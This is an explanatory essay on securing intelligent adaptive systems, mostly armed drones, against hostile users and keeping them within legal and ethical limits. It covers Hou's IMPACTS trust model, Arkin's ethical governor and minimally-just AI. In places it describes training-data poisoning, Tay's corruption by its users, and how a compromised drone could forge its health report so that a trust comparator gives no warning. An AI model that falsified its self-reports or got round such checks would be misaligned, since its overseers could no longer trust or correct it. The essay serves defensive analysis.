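# Securing intelligent adaptive systems against hostile users and keeping them within ethical and legal limits

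## What intelligent adaptive systems are and how hostile users could misuse them

An intelligent adaptive system is a machine or software agent that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to adapt its behaviour or interface to its operator, task and surroundings. Examples include some patrol drones, tutoring programs and driver aids. These systems pose a security problem because criminals, armed groups and other hostile users may use them for their own purposes. They also pose a problem of conduct, because they should stay within moral, ethical and legal limits, including the rules of their mission, whoever operates them. Most of the literature on both problems concerns military drones and weapons.

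"Intelligent adaptive system" is a term from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Hou, Banbury and Burns (2014), in *Intelligent Adaptive Systems*, describe systems that sense their users and environment and adjust their support as the situation changes, ideally without the user noticing. Hou, Wang, Trajkovic and colleagues (2022), in *IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine*, divide a typical system into four modules. One assesses the situation and another assesses the user's state. The third, an adaptation engine, uses both assessments and stored models of the task, the machine and the world to determine what should change. The fourth, the interface, presents the change to the user. The system then monitors the effect, which completes the feedback loop.

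Fixed automation has no such loop. Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021), in *IMPACTS*, give the example of a macro, a stored sequence of commands that can fail as soon as its inputs or environment differ from what its author expected. Their civil example of an adaptive system is a car navigation unit that receives a traffic jam report, tells the driver and proposes another route. They also imagine a more capable version, linked to the speed sensors and brakes. If the driver were going the wrong way or too fast to stop, it would stop the car without asking. Hou and Kobierski (2006), in *Intelligent Adaptive Interfaces*, reported on a military interface for controlling several drones from an aircraft. Its software agents changed the displays and controls in real time as the mission and the operator's state changed, whereas a fixed console would show the same screens whether the operator was rested or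 overloaded.

Adaptation makes a system harder to secure in two ways. First, an adaptive system takes in more data, including signals about its own user, and an attacker can tamper with any of it. Second, a change in behavior probably means something is wrong with a fixed machine, but it may be normal for an adaptive one. Designers also aim for adjustments that users don't notice, which makes an intruder's changes easier to hide.

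### Four routes to someone else's machine

In a hypothetical example, a state fighting an armed group guards a commercial port with armed patrol drones. The drones choose their own routes, learn what normal harbour traffic looks like and simplify the operator's screen when she is busy. They may fire only after she confirms the target and headquarters, as the tasking authority, gives permission. A tasking authority is the person or headquarters whose permission a force needs before it uses a weapon. The armed group might forge satellite position signals, steal the operator's account or capture a drone that comes down outside the fence.

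Subversion means making someone else's system serve the attacker, and there are four main ways to gain from a system like this one. One is to **deceive** it by feeding it false information, without touching its software or its operators. Military systems often combine radar, cameras and infrared sensors in many places, and Hou and colleagues point out that an adversary can interfere with each of them. Attackers who know how a system classifies what it sees can also arrange the scene so that it misreads a threat as harmless. At the port, forged position signals could put a drone over the harbour while its instruments place it over open sea. A rule against firing inside the harbour wall would then not prevent the drone from firing there, even though the rule was coded correctly and nobody had altered it.

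An attacker can also **command** the system by sending it orders that it accepts as genuine. Ross Anderson, in *What Is Security Engineering?*, warns that when "Alice" logs in, the login may prove only that somebody holds her credential, perhaps a colleague who borrowed her card, a thief who stole her phone or an intruder on her laptop. In his civilian example, many recent cars unlock by sending an encrypted challenge to the key in the owner's pocket and checking the reply. If the key is lying near the front door of the house, a thief with a radio relay can pass the exchange between key and car, and open the car without breaking the encryption. The armed group with an operator's stolen account would be in much the same position as the thief.

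The third way is to **corrupt** the software or the data from which it learned. Hou and colleagues explain that in a poisoning attack, someone makes small changes to the training data, perhaps to a few pixels in each image, so that the finished model misclassifies things or makes poor decisions. A system that keeps learning while in use can be corrupted by a cruder method. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversation. Internet users quickly taught it to make offensive statements, and needed no technical knowledge to do so. The armed group could corrupt the port drones by sending innocent boats along the same route every night for a month, until the drones treated traffic there as normal.

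Finally, a hostile user can **possess** a system by capturing it, buying it, receiving it from a sponsor or building it. Chertoff (2018), in *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation*, notes that Hezbollah had flown Iranian-made military drones since 2004, and that Islamic State and Mexican cartels had adapted commercial ones. Possession gives the attacker time and privacy, with no need to deceive a rightful operator. The software's limits last only until the new owner is able and willing to remove them.

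An attacker can use one route to prepare for another. For example, a group that takes a captured drone apart may learn how to deceive the rest of the fleet. But a defence against one route can be useless against another. A drone that accepts only signed commands can still be misled by a forged position signal, and a better position receiver will not stop an attacker who has a stolen password.

### Why non-state actors are a special case

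A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a state's authority, such as an armed group, a criminal gang or a lone attacker. Chertoff argues that non-state actors are far more likely than states to use autonomous weapons disastrously. Before professional militaries field a new weapon, they want assurance that it is predictable and will stay under command. A terrorist group has less need for predictability and control, and a weapon that strikes indiscriminately may suit it well if it aims to spread fear.

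International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, does bind armed groups and individuals as well as states, so these groups mostly escape enforcement rather than legal obligation. Some of them, including Hezbollah, also have their own commanders and discipline. But safeguards that work through orders, training and courts martial do little to restrain someone who answers to no chain of command.

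Commercial supply makes this worse. By 2018, Chertoff wrote, all the parts for an autonomous drone were on sale off the shelf or online. Chertoff thought hostile groups instead lacked tacit knowledge, the feel for a technology that comes from working with it, because the devices they had built were crude. One cartel drone carried its bomb on a string, with a separate radio detonator. Islamic State's hackers mostly bought their tools because they were bad at writing them. Chertoff therefore expected such groups to acquire advanced systems from outside, and recommended export controls. The argument about software no longer holds up well, because AI models now write and debug programs for anyone who asks. The rest may hold up better, because these models do not supply practice with airframes and explosives.

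### Law, orders and ethics

The limits on a system come from different sources. International humanitarian law comes from treaties and long-standing state practice. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force. They can be much stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids. No single body sets ethical standards, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* adds that people in one region may condemn what people in another accept.

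A single act can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a port drone finds a fighter from the armed group asleep in a moored boat, with nobody else near, and the operator has the drone fire. On the usual reading of humanitarian law this is a lawful attack. A fighting member of an organised armed group remains a target while asleep, unless he has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. But the port's rules of engagement allow fire only at a boat that keeps coming after a warning, so the strike breaks them. Whether it was ethical is open to argument. A patrol launch could have arrested the man ten minutes later, and many people would say that this made the killing wrong. (Without an armed conflict the legal answer would change as well, because the much tighter rules on police use of lethal force would apply.)

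The difference also matters for security. Unlike a treaty, the rules of engagement can change overnight through a message from headquarters to the drones, and an attacker can try to forge that message.

### Why security and lawful conduct need each other

A perfectly secure drone carries out the orders of its rightful operator and no one else, even if the order is to sink a fishing boat. Securing the drone does not determine which orders its operator may give.

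Limits without security are no better, because someone can alter them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how small the alteration can be. They used two humanoid robots, one standing in for a human and the other acting as its assistant. The floor had two buttons, one right and one wrong, and only the assistant had information about which was which. About once a second, software called an ethical layer simulated the assistant's five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. For each option, it gave each robot a score, *q*, which was higher the farther that robot ended up from the wrong button. The assistant then took the option with the highest total, provided the options differed enough to matter.

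Everything turned on how the program computed that total:

- **Ethical:** total = *q*(human). The assistant waved the human away from the wrong button and otherwise did not interfere.
- **Competitive:** total = *q*(robot). The assistant went to the right button itself, whatever the human was doing.
- **Aggressive:** total = −*q*(human). When the human was heading for the right button, the assistant pointed to the wrong one.

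The three versions of the robot differed by one line of code. Whether it was helping or cheating a person, the robot needed the same ability to predict what that person would do. Winfield later wrote in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) that keeping ethical rules in a few lines of code creates a single point of vulnerability.

The researchers were editing their own program, so the experiment shows how little an intruder would have to change, but not how hard it would be to gain access. A few lines in one known place are also easier to lock and inspect than rules spread through a large learned model. Vanderelst and Winfield considered a lock that would require a robot to authenticate its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted that it would deter determined hackers or unethical designers, and concluded that preventing misuse is a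 matter for legislation. That may be right, but they did not test the lock, so their conclusion rests more on judgement than on experimental evidence.

### Trust, trustworthiness and "trusted"

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake, and trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that trust. Lacher's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, written for the American research organisation MITRE, distinguishes the two and includes deliberate attack among the conditions in which a system must keep working. Schneider (2007) considers a system trustworthy only if it does everything its users expect and nothing else, despite attacks, failures, operator errors and software flaws, and if there are compelling grounds for believing this. Adaptive systems have difficulty meeting the requirement to do nothing unexpected because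 they are designed to change their behaviour.

Hou and colleagues define trustworthiness as the *perceived* capability or integrity of the machine, which makes it a matter of opinion. Under that definition, an attacker who makes a compromised drone look healthy raises its trustworthiness. A stricter sense that doesn't depend on perception is therefore more useful for security. Calibrated trust is then trust that matches the system's actual trustworthiness. An operator who approves every target proposed by a drone working from forged position data trusts it too much, and one who grounds a sound drone after a single false alarm probably trusts it too little.

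Security engineers use "trusted" in a third sense. *What Is Security Engineering?* follows the US National Security Agency (NSA) in defining a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy. Anderson's example of someone "trusted but not trustworthy" is an NSA employee caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet. At the port, the satellite receiver is a trusted component if the firing rule depends on the drone's position, even if the operator has never heard of the receiver or thinks it is unreliable.

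### Five views

Hou (2025), in *Interaction-Centred Design for Engineering A Resilient Human-AI Symbiotic Partnership*, still listed trust, accountability, law and ethics among the issues in teaming people with AI, and assumed that a fully fail-proof system is hard to design. There are five main views on how to respond. The trust-model view is that ethical and legal limits should be built into the shared work of operator and machine, guided by a model of what trust depends on, such as IMPACTS. The machine-ethics view is that the machine should have a component that checks each proposed act against coded rules and refuses the unlawful ones. The security-engineering view is that the guarantee of staying within limits should depend on a small verified part that does not learn and can overrule the parts that do. The access view is that hostile users should be kept from obtaining or operating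 the system at all. The human-responsibility view is that the law binds people and not machines, so people must make the decisions and answer for them.

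## The trust-model view: build the limits into the work of operator and machine

The trust-model view comes mainly from Ming Hou, a scientist at Defence Research and Development Canada, the research agency of the Canadian defence department. People follow leaders whom they consider both able and honest, and Hou and colleagues argue by analogy that trust in a machine needs both capability and integrity. A port drone that spots every boat but fires on the wrong ones has capability but lacks integrity. Some autonomous systems already outperform people at particular tasks, so Hou and colleagues focus mainly on how to give them integrity.

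*Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* (Hou, 2024) takes its definition of integrity from the ethos of the Canadian Armed Forces. The definition rules out any conduct that is harmful, discriminatory, illegal or inappropriate. (No weapon could literally meet that standard, so "harmful" presumably means wrongfully harmful.) The theory therefore makes legal and ethical limits conditions of trust, and the operator has no good reason to rely on a drone that breaks them, even if it flies well.

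This view is appealing partly because it deals with honest mistakes. Hou's team built its main example after simulator trials in which drone crews lost track of the situation and failed their missions, partly because they did not know the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict well enough. In a trial in January 2015, one of two crews struck a target without checking for collateral damage. The crew was experienced and had no hostile intent. A display of the checks and permissions still missing might have helped, but better passwords would not have, because the order came from the rightful crew.

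The trust-model view also accounts for the risk that users will not accept a safeguard. Hou and colleagues warn that users may reject a system whose designers considered only technology and operations. An operator who finds a safety check a nuisance will probably look for a way around it, and she knows the system better than most attackers do. She has less reason to bypass the check if it also saves her effort.

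### The seven parts of IMPACTS

IMPACTS stands for intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. Hou and colleagues drew these seven properties from a review of earlier trust models, most of which they considered too complex or too remote from practice for designers to use. They offer the list as design guidance and acknowledge that it still needs empirical validation.

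Five of the parts concern everyday teamwork:

- **Measurability:** people can observe the system's behaviour, measure its actions and analyse its patterns over time. Nobody can inspect a machine's intentions directly, so they have to infer them from this record.
- **Performance:** the system does what its designers meant it to do, consistently, with few errors and in ways that people can predict.
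- **Adaptivity:** the system learns what its operator wants, and changes its behaviour when the operator, the task or the surroundings change.
- **Communication:** information flows both ways, at a time and in a form that suits the recipient. Hou and colleagues contrast this with telephone menus that make callers listen to every option, which would be unacceptable in battle.
- **Transparency:** the operator can see what the system is doing, why it is doing it, and what it expects to happen next.

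These properties can conflict. The more a drone adapts, the harder it is to predict, and Hou and colleagues note that unexpected actions can make trust fall quickly. Transparency has drawbacks too. They cite Tove Helldin's 2014 doctoral thesis, which found that people trusted a system more when they could see how accurate and how uncertain its sensors were, but also had more work to do and took longer to decide. An operator facing a fast-approaching boat may not have that time.

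### Intention, ethics and law

Intention is the part of the trust model that covers ethics and law. At its simplest, it requires the machine to identify what its human partner is trying to achieve, and the partner to see that the machine is working towards the same goal. Hou and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of what happens when a pilot wants one action and the automation carries out another.

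Hou and colleagues then extend the idea from teamwork to morality. Machines can already track and fire at targets without human involvement, so designers must ask "should we?" as well as "can we?" People also judge an act partly by the intention behind it. Hou and colleagues cite the ethical principle of double effect, which permits an act with a bad result if there is no malicious intent and the harm is not out of proportion to the good expected. They argue that an operator who understands what the machine is trying to do can judge whether its conduct is ethical and lawful.

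This is plausible, but it has limits. A drone's display can show the goal it is pursuing and the harm it predicts, even though the drone has no malice to detect. At the port, the operator would learn a good deal from a display that read "stop this boat, nobody else within range." She would still have to decide whether stopping the boat was worth any harm to bystanders, and the display can be wrong about who is within range.

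A hostile user creates a harder problem. Hou requires an AI system to act in line with both the human's intentions and ethical norms or values. With a law-abiding operator, the two requirements mostly agree. If the armed group has stolen her account, they conflict, and the definition does not rank them. The drone's skill at learning what its partner wants would then help it learn what the thief wants.

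Hou and colleagues cite one idea that could help. In 2009 Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed replacements for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. One would forbid people to deploy a robot unless people and robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Another would have the robot respond to people as appropriate for their roles, so that a dock worker could tell a port drone to keep clear of a crane but could not order it to fire. This second law would give the robot a basis for disobeying some people, but the robot has to identify who is speaking, and an attacker using a stolen account would appear to have its owner's role.

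### Security, and how to explain it

Hou and colleagues require a secure system to keep behaving as designed, within rules or laws, even while under attack. This is a very strong requirement, and the defences they list fall far short of it. They suggest countering poisoned training data by training on samples of the data and removing outliers, the records that look unlike the rest. This may catch a crude attack, but it would be less useful against the armed group's plan to send innocent boats along one route every night for a month, because by the end of the month those boats would no longer be unusual.

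They also mention blockchains, shared records that nobody can change without being noticed. A blockchain could help an investigator find out who authorised a strike, but it would also preserve any forged position report entered in it.

The more distinctive part of their account concerns what to tell people about security. Hou and colleagues adopt a distinction by the security researcher Wolter Pieters. **Explanations for confidence** tell people how they are protected without detailing the mechanism. They suit things that people rely on without really choosing to, such as the electricity supply. **Explanations for trust** describe a system's inner workings so that people can decide whether to rely on it. Pieters recommends the first kind for security and the second for AI decisions. He argues that too much detail about security can defeat its purpose and make people trust the system less.

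At the port, an explanation for confidence might be a line on the operator's screen stating that the drones accept only authenticated commands. An explanation for trust would show her why the software had classed a boat as hostile: its speed, its heading and the object on its deck. The division seems sensible, and leaving the details of the defences off the screen also hides them from anyone looking over her shoulder. But she cannot check the line about authentication, which would read the same if an intruder were sending authenticated commands from her colleague's account.

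### The Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement

The main worked example of IMPACTS is the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement, a decision aid for the crew of an armed drone. It guides them from the identification of a target to the release of a weapon. Hou and colleagues count ten steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The crew completes a checklist to identify the target positively.
2. The crew notifies the tasking authority.
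3. The crew requests permission to use force against the target.
4. The crew and the software estimate the collateral damage.
5. At the same time, the crew plans the attack and the choice of weapon.
6. The crew notifies the tasking authority that the drone is ready.
7. The crew requests permission to release the weapon.
8. If the weapon needs it, the crew marks the target with a laser.
9. The crew releases the weapon.
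10. Throughout all this, someone keeps the target in view.

The tasking authority therefore rules on two requests. At step 3, after the identification, it decides whether to use force at all, and at step 7, once the planning and damage estimate are complete, it decides whether to fire now. The crew commander must validate the checklist behind each request before it goes out. The tasking authority can open that checklist, flag missing or inadequate items, and send the request back with instructions for correcting it.

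Each participant has a different view of the same process. A shared "state board" shows finished and unfinished steps in different colours, so everyone can see where the engagement stands and, if it has stalled, why. In the experimental version, another view records the engagement for later review. Investigators could also use this record after a strike that went wrong to see who had confirmed what.

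The software displays the steps and also checks the proposed strike. When an order to launch a lethal weapon arrives, it gathers information about the target area, the available drones and their weapons. It then checks the strike against the rules of engagement, legal rules and standard procedures that programmers have stored in it. If the strike fails the check, the software blocks the lethal weapon and sends the tasking authority an alternative, such as a non-lethal one. The tasking authority can then change the strike or call it off. This check resembles an ethical governor, the central device of the machine-ethics view, but here it is one step in a procedure in which people act before and after it.

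The pathway has to be adaptive because missions change. A drone may be watching a suspect's daily routine when soldiers nearby come under fire, and the new mission has different steps and rules. Hou and colleagues want the software to detect such a change from its data and bring up the right checklist. The crew can instead change the rules of engagement in the software by hand. This helps an honest crew in a hurry, but an intruder with a crew account might use the same function to pick looser rules, and would then pass the check without having to break it. The tasking authority might notice, since the display lists the rules in effect.

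### The pathway at the port

In an invented example, a port drone detects a fast boat heading for the fuel berth at two in the morning. The operator warns it by loudspeaker, but the boat keeps coming. She completes the identification checklist, which includes the warning because the port's rules of engagement require one, and headquarters gives permission to use force.

While she plans the attack, the software detects a ferry with sixty people aboard, forty metres from the boat's path. The only drone in range carries an explosive missile. A stored rule forbids a strike that is likely to hurt passengers, so the software blocks the missile and suggests that headquarters send the patrol launch to foul the boat's propeller. Headquarters agrees. If the boat had turned into open water, the strike would have passed the check, but the operator would still have needed a second permission to fire.

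The pathway would also stop the attack on the fighter asleep in his moored boat. Humanitarian law would probably allow that strike, but nobody had warned him, so the operator could not honestly complete the checklist. A strength of the design is that it can hold a crew to orders that are stricter than the law. It helps less with the ethical question of whether a patrol launch could have arrested him instead, because the checklist would cover that only if somebody had thought to include it.

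All of this depends on accurate data about the harbour. If an attacker removes the ferry from the data, the same check passes and headquarters sees a request with no apparent problem. The two human decisions and the software check may all rely on one data feed, in which case they are not separate barriers.

### Autonomous Warrior 2018

The pathway's main test came in November 2018 at Autonomous Warrior, a three-week military exercise in Australia. Researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States had combined several prototypes, including the pathway, into one system for controlling many uncrewed vehicles at once. The pathway tracked which vehicles the system was considering for an attack, estimated collateral damage automatically and checked whether the planned effect was lethal or non-lethal.

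Seven military experts took part in live and simulated trials. In the live trials, they watched an experienced operator direct a mix of real and simulated vehicles through three scenarios. In the simulated trials, the experts took turns as operator and had to protect a piece of infrastructure from hostile intruders, a task similar to the port example.

The experts rated the whole control system twice, once after their turn as operator and once at the end of the exercise. They scored it from 1 (low) to 7 (high) on seven dimensions of trust: reliability, dependability, predictability, availability, resilience, safety and security. Only security is also one of the seven parts of IMPACTS, so the experts did not score the system on intention, the part that covers ethics and law.

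Hou and colleagues report that four of the seven experts named the pathway among the system's top three strengths. One expert valued that "it doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission", and another called it the most trustworthy part of the system. Others found it logical and easy to use, and thought it reduced the operator's stress. This is good evidence that trained people found the pathway helpful. Their willingness to use it matters because crews in the earlier simulator trials had skipped steps.

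It is weak evidence for anything more. The evaluators could not score the pathway separately because so many prototypes were running together, so the evidence about it consists of comments and debriefings from seven people. The paper reports no comparison with crews who worked without it. The experts gave their opinion of how well the system would resist accidental or deliberate attacks, but the paper reports no results from an actual attack. An expert who watches a system behave well for three weeks learns something about its reliability, but not much about what a determined intruder could do to it.

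The trial provides even less evidence about IMPACTS itself. Hou's team had published the pathway concept in 2016, years before the paper that set out the full model, so the model's seven parts may partly describe a design that already existed. A different theory of trust could also have led to much the same checklist. Hou and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the exercise had assessed the model's validity only indirectly and that the model needed direct tests.

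Later accounts were less careful than the 2021 paper, whose wording is the better guide. Hou and Wang (2022) stated in a magazine article that large-scale military exercises had validated the model. Hou repeated the claim in 2024 and cited the 2021 paper for it.

### Managing trust while the system runs

A checklist does not show whether an operator is relying on an adaptive system too much or too little. In 2024 Hou proposed a trust management system to address this. Its central component is a comparator, which checks the operator's trust in the adaptive system against the trust that system deserves.

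The software first estimates the operator's trust before the mission, from her general tendency to trust such machines. During the mission it adjusts this estimate for the situation and for any difference between what she expected the robot to do and what it did. To estimate how much trust the robot deserves, the software starts with how trustworthy the robot seems to her and corrects this with the robot's assessment of itself. When the comparison of the two estimates falls outside set thresholds, the comparator sends a "trust repair" request to the adaptation engine, which identifies the cause of the mismatch and picks a response.

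Hou gives the example of a robot that arrives late because it lost its satellite position signal and had to navigate by a slower method. The interface apologises, explains the cause, and promises to warn the operator earlier next time. It also suggests that she control the robot by hand until the signal returns. Hou rules out blame and denial as unethical ways to repair trust, so the interface could not blame the operator for the delay or insist that the robot was on time.

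Hou does not publish a formula for the comparison. The simplest version subtracts one number from the other:

gap = operator's trust − system's trustworthiness

The trust manager acts if the operator's trust and the machine's trustworthiness differ by more than some tolerance. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the port operator's trust is 0.9, the drone's trustworthiness is 0.6 because fog has degraded its camera, and the tolerance is 0.2. The gap is 0.3, so she is trusting the drone too much. The system might show her how poor the camera image is and ask her to confirm the boat's identity by radar. If her trust then falls to 0.7, the gap is 0.1 and the trust manager does nothing more.

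If her trust had been 0.3, the gap would have been −0.3 and the system would have tried to restore some of it. Hou's late robot is an example. Too much trust is the more dangerous error when the machine is armed. The system needs to respond to excess trust by lowering it, since an apology or a reassuring explanation would raise it further.

The estimate of trustworthiness is also open to attack. Part of it comes from the robot's own report, which a hostile user who has corrupted the robot may be able to falsify. Suppose the drone deserves a score of 0.2 but reports good enough health to raise the estimate to 0.9. The operator's trust of 0.9 then matches the estimate, so the comparator gives no warning. A forged position signal could have the same effect without any tampering, because the drone would not detect that it was in the wrong place and so would not report a problem. An independent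 health check would help with the corrupted drone, but it would have to rely on something the attacker could not reach.

### What actually stops the weapon

The pathway and the trust manager do different jobs, though they are easily misread as one device that uses trust to enforce the law. The table keeps the tolerance at 0.2 and varies the operator's trust, the outcome of the collateral damage check and the answer from headquarters. All the values are invented.

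| Operator's trust | Drone's trustworthiness | Trust manager | Collateral damage check | Headquarters | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Acts | Fails | Not asked to release | Blocked |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | Does nothing | Fails | Not asked to release | Blocked |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | Does nothing | Passes | Says no | Blocked |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Acts | Passes | Says yes | Free to fire |

In the two middle rows, trust is well calibrated but the weapon stays blocked. In the last row, the operator trusts the drone too much and may still fire. The coded rules and the people whose permission the procedure requires are what block the weapon. The trust score doesn't affect this, because in Hou's design the comparator sends its output to the adaptation engine and not to the weapon.

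A designer could connect the two, for example by requiring a second operator's approval whenever the gap exceeds the tolerance. This might be worth doing, because a large gap is a sign that human judgement is less reliable than usual. But this would be another coded rule that depends on the trust score, so an attacker who could forge the score could disable the rule.

Trust still affects how well the limits work. An operator who trusts the drone too much may tick the identification checklist without looking, and the coded rules then rely on a check she never made. Calibrated trust would make her check more useful. Experiments on over-reliance give mixed answers about whether measuring trust leads people to better decisions.

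### Certificates and newer tests

Hou and Wang suggest including trust and ethics in the formal testing that engineers do before a system is used. Evaluators would measure trust in the system and review its design for ethical problems. They would also quantify trade-offs, such as performance against potential misuse. A system that passed could receive a "trust certificate", an "ethics certificate" or both. The proposal also covers civil systems, including surgical robots, home care robots and autonomous transport.

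Certificates of this kind could be useful to a buyer who cannot test a drone, and would force designers to write down what they had checked. But Hou and Wang acknowledge that someone still has to find or develop a framework for the tests. They set no pass mark, and one seems hard to define, because high trust in a bad system is a fault. A trust certificate would make more sense if it recorded how closely people's trust followed the system's real performance, including under attack. Even then, it would describe only the system as tested, and a hostile owner could rewrite the software to remove the limits while still holding the certificate.

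Hou's 2024 paper left tests of the trust manager, in simulation and in the field, to future work. The closest study since then, *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), used about 200 hours of test data collected from a real aircraft between 2021 and 2023. The aircraft was a two-seat light aeroplane with software that could taxi, take off, fly and land it, while a safety pilot on board or on the ground could take over. Three engineers and two pilots reviewed videos and instrument records and rated how much they had trusted the software at each point, from 0 to 1. They also rated their threshold, the trust they would have needed to leave the software in control. In the IMPACTS homeostasis model, the version of IMPACTS that treats trust as a changing quantity, a person intervenes when trust drops below the threshold.

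The threshold was low while the aircraft taxied, rose during take-off and was highest at landing. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software. In level flight the software was smoother and more precise than the human pilot, and trust slowly grew. But pilots also took over for reasons unrelated to danger. Some preferred to taxi by hand because the software drove too gently for them. In certain test manoeuvres that shook the aircraft, pilots accepted larger movements when flying it themselves, although they knew the software had finer control.

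Wang and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, that nobody recorded trust at the time. Participants also inferred their past trust partly from when they had disengaged the software, so the ratings cannot independently confirm that low trust causes people to disengage it. Five of the seven authors worked for the company that makes the software. Wang and colleagues conclude that models built from lists of trust factors help to interpret behaviour but cannot yet give detailed numerical predictions. That is a serious problem for a trust manager, which needs a number accurate enough to compare with a threshold during flight.

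Even when a machine is right to block an order, its operator may lose trust in it and try to bypass it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) tracked people's trust over time when a robot simply refused and when it also explained why. The experiment matters because the pathway assumes that people will accept a refusal if it comes with a reason and an alternative. An armed group with a captured drone would ignore the explanation and try to remove the block.

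## The machine-ethics view: give the machine a component that refuses unlawful acts

In the Authority Pathway, a software check of whether an act is lawful is one step in a procedure that people run. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build moral rules into machines, would place the check inside the machine, between the software that chooses an act and the parts that carry it out. The check would still work if the operator were tired, careless or out of radio contact. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed the best-known such design for armed robots and described it in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

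### Why a machine might obey the law better than a soldier

Arkin's argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* starts from a 2006 US military survey of soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and fewer than half would have reported a team member for unethical behaviour. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. Although the troops reported receiving ethics training, more than a quarter had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond.

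A robot might do better because it has no need to protect itself. It can hold its fire until the target's identity is certain, while a frightened soldier might shoot first. Designers can also leave out anger and fear. Arkin also says a robot need not share the human habit of bending new information to fit expectations, a habit that may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Future robots may have better sensors and combine reports from more sources. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence alone might restrain them. Arkin expects such machines to behave better than people, though not perfectly.

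The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short, but it is not evidence about machines. Arkin's point about self-preservation seems the strongest, because it depends on robots lacking that instinct and not on technology yet to be invented. A port drone can fly close to a suspicious boat for a better look, and the worst likely result is the loss of the drone. The point about expectations is weaker, because software that has learned from examples can also mistake a new scene for a familiar one.

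Remote piloting provides only part of the benefit, because it removes the fear of death but not the other weaknesses on Arkin's list. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe fatigue, distress and mental overload among drone pilots, which slow their reactions and lead to errors.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin calls the component that makes this check the ethical governor, after the mechanical governor that kept a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's team built a prototype for a simulated armed drone, which works as follows:

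1. **Proposed action.** The drone's control software proposes an attack on a target.
2. **Evidence.** The governor converts sensor and mission data into simple statements, such as "target identified", "target inside the permitted zone" or "target near a hospital". The identification counts only if its certainty reaches a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares these statements with every active prohibition. A single match blocks the attack.
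4. **Obligations.** It then looks for an active rule that requires an attack on this kind of target. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
5. **Proportionality.** It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that would probably destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. It compares that harm with a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target.
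6. **Permission or suppression.** If the attack passes every check, the weapon may fire. Otherwise the drone carries on with its mission without firing, and the governor reports the rule that blocked the attack.

Leaving out the search for the best weapon, the test is:

permit = (certainty ≥ threshold) AND (no prohibition applies) AND (at least one obligation applies) AND (expected harm ≤ limit for this target)

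The obligation check blocks even an attack that the law allows if no rule requires it. For example, if the only obligation in the port's rules is to stop a boat that keeps coming after a warning, the governor would block the strike on the fighter asleep in his moored boat.

Arkin's team demonstrated the prototype in two invented scenarios. In one, the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted zone. The control software proposed an attack, but the governor suppressed it because a coded rule forbade attacks near cultural landmarks, including cemeteries. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor tried different release positions for a 500-pound bomb until it found one that would damage neither building. It then permitted the attack, although the people in the taxi might die.

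The taxi passed because of a small table that set how much collateral damage was allowed at each of five levels of military importance: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The researchers made up these values for the demonstration. In doing so, they decided how much danger to a taxi's passengers a convoy justified, and the governor applied that decision correctly.

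The simulation also supplied confident identifications, which real sensors often cannot provide. Arkin lists better recognition of combatants and noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain, along with turning treaties and battlefield ethics into a form machines can use.

### Who overrode what

Each rule in the prototype has a plain-language description, a record of its origin and a switch. Staff use the switch to activate the rules of engagement for a particular mission. In Arkin's design, it can also mark a rule that an operator has overridden. Rules from the law of war are stored separately in long-term memory, and two key-holders must give permission to change them. Routledge, in its summary of the 2009 book, also mentions a mechanism that advises operators of their ultimate responsibility.

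If the system keeps these entries with names and times, an investigator can find out who switched off which rule before a strike. This helps if a commander tries to deny having given an order. But because the rules can be overridden, the governor's refusal is not final. The armed group could also override a rule if it were using the port operator's stolen account, and the record would name her.

### Minimally-just AI: code only the clear prohibitions

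Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think Arkin's governor leaves too much interpretation to software. They call the governor "maximally-just" because it reasons about everything that is ethically permissible, including proportionality. Each extra judgement gives the software another chance to make a fatal mistake. They propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which contains only a short list of hard-coded prohibitions.

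A MinAI weapon receives its target through the normal military process. On the way to the target, it looks for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places, signs of surrender, and people who are out of the fight. If it detects one of these unexpectedly, it aborts the attack. It never selects its own target or weighs lives against military gains.

Galliott and Scholz have ordinary accidents in mind, such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it, but their proposal is also relevant to hostile users. In one of their examples, someone steals a police officer's handgun and kills with it. They suggest that designers could prevent a weapon from firing at people when an unauthorised person holds it.

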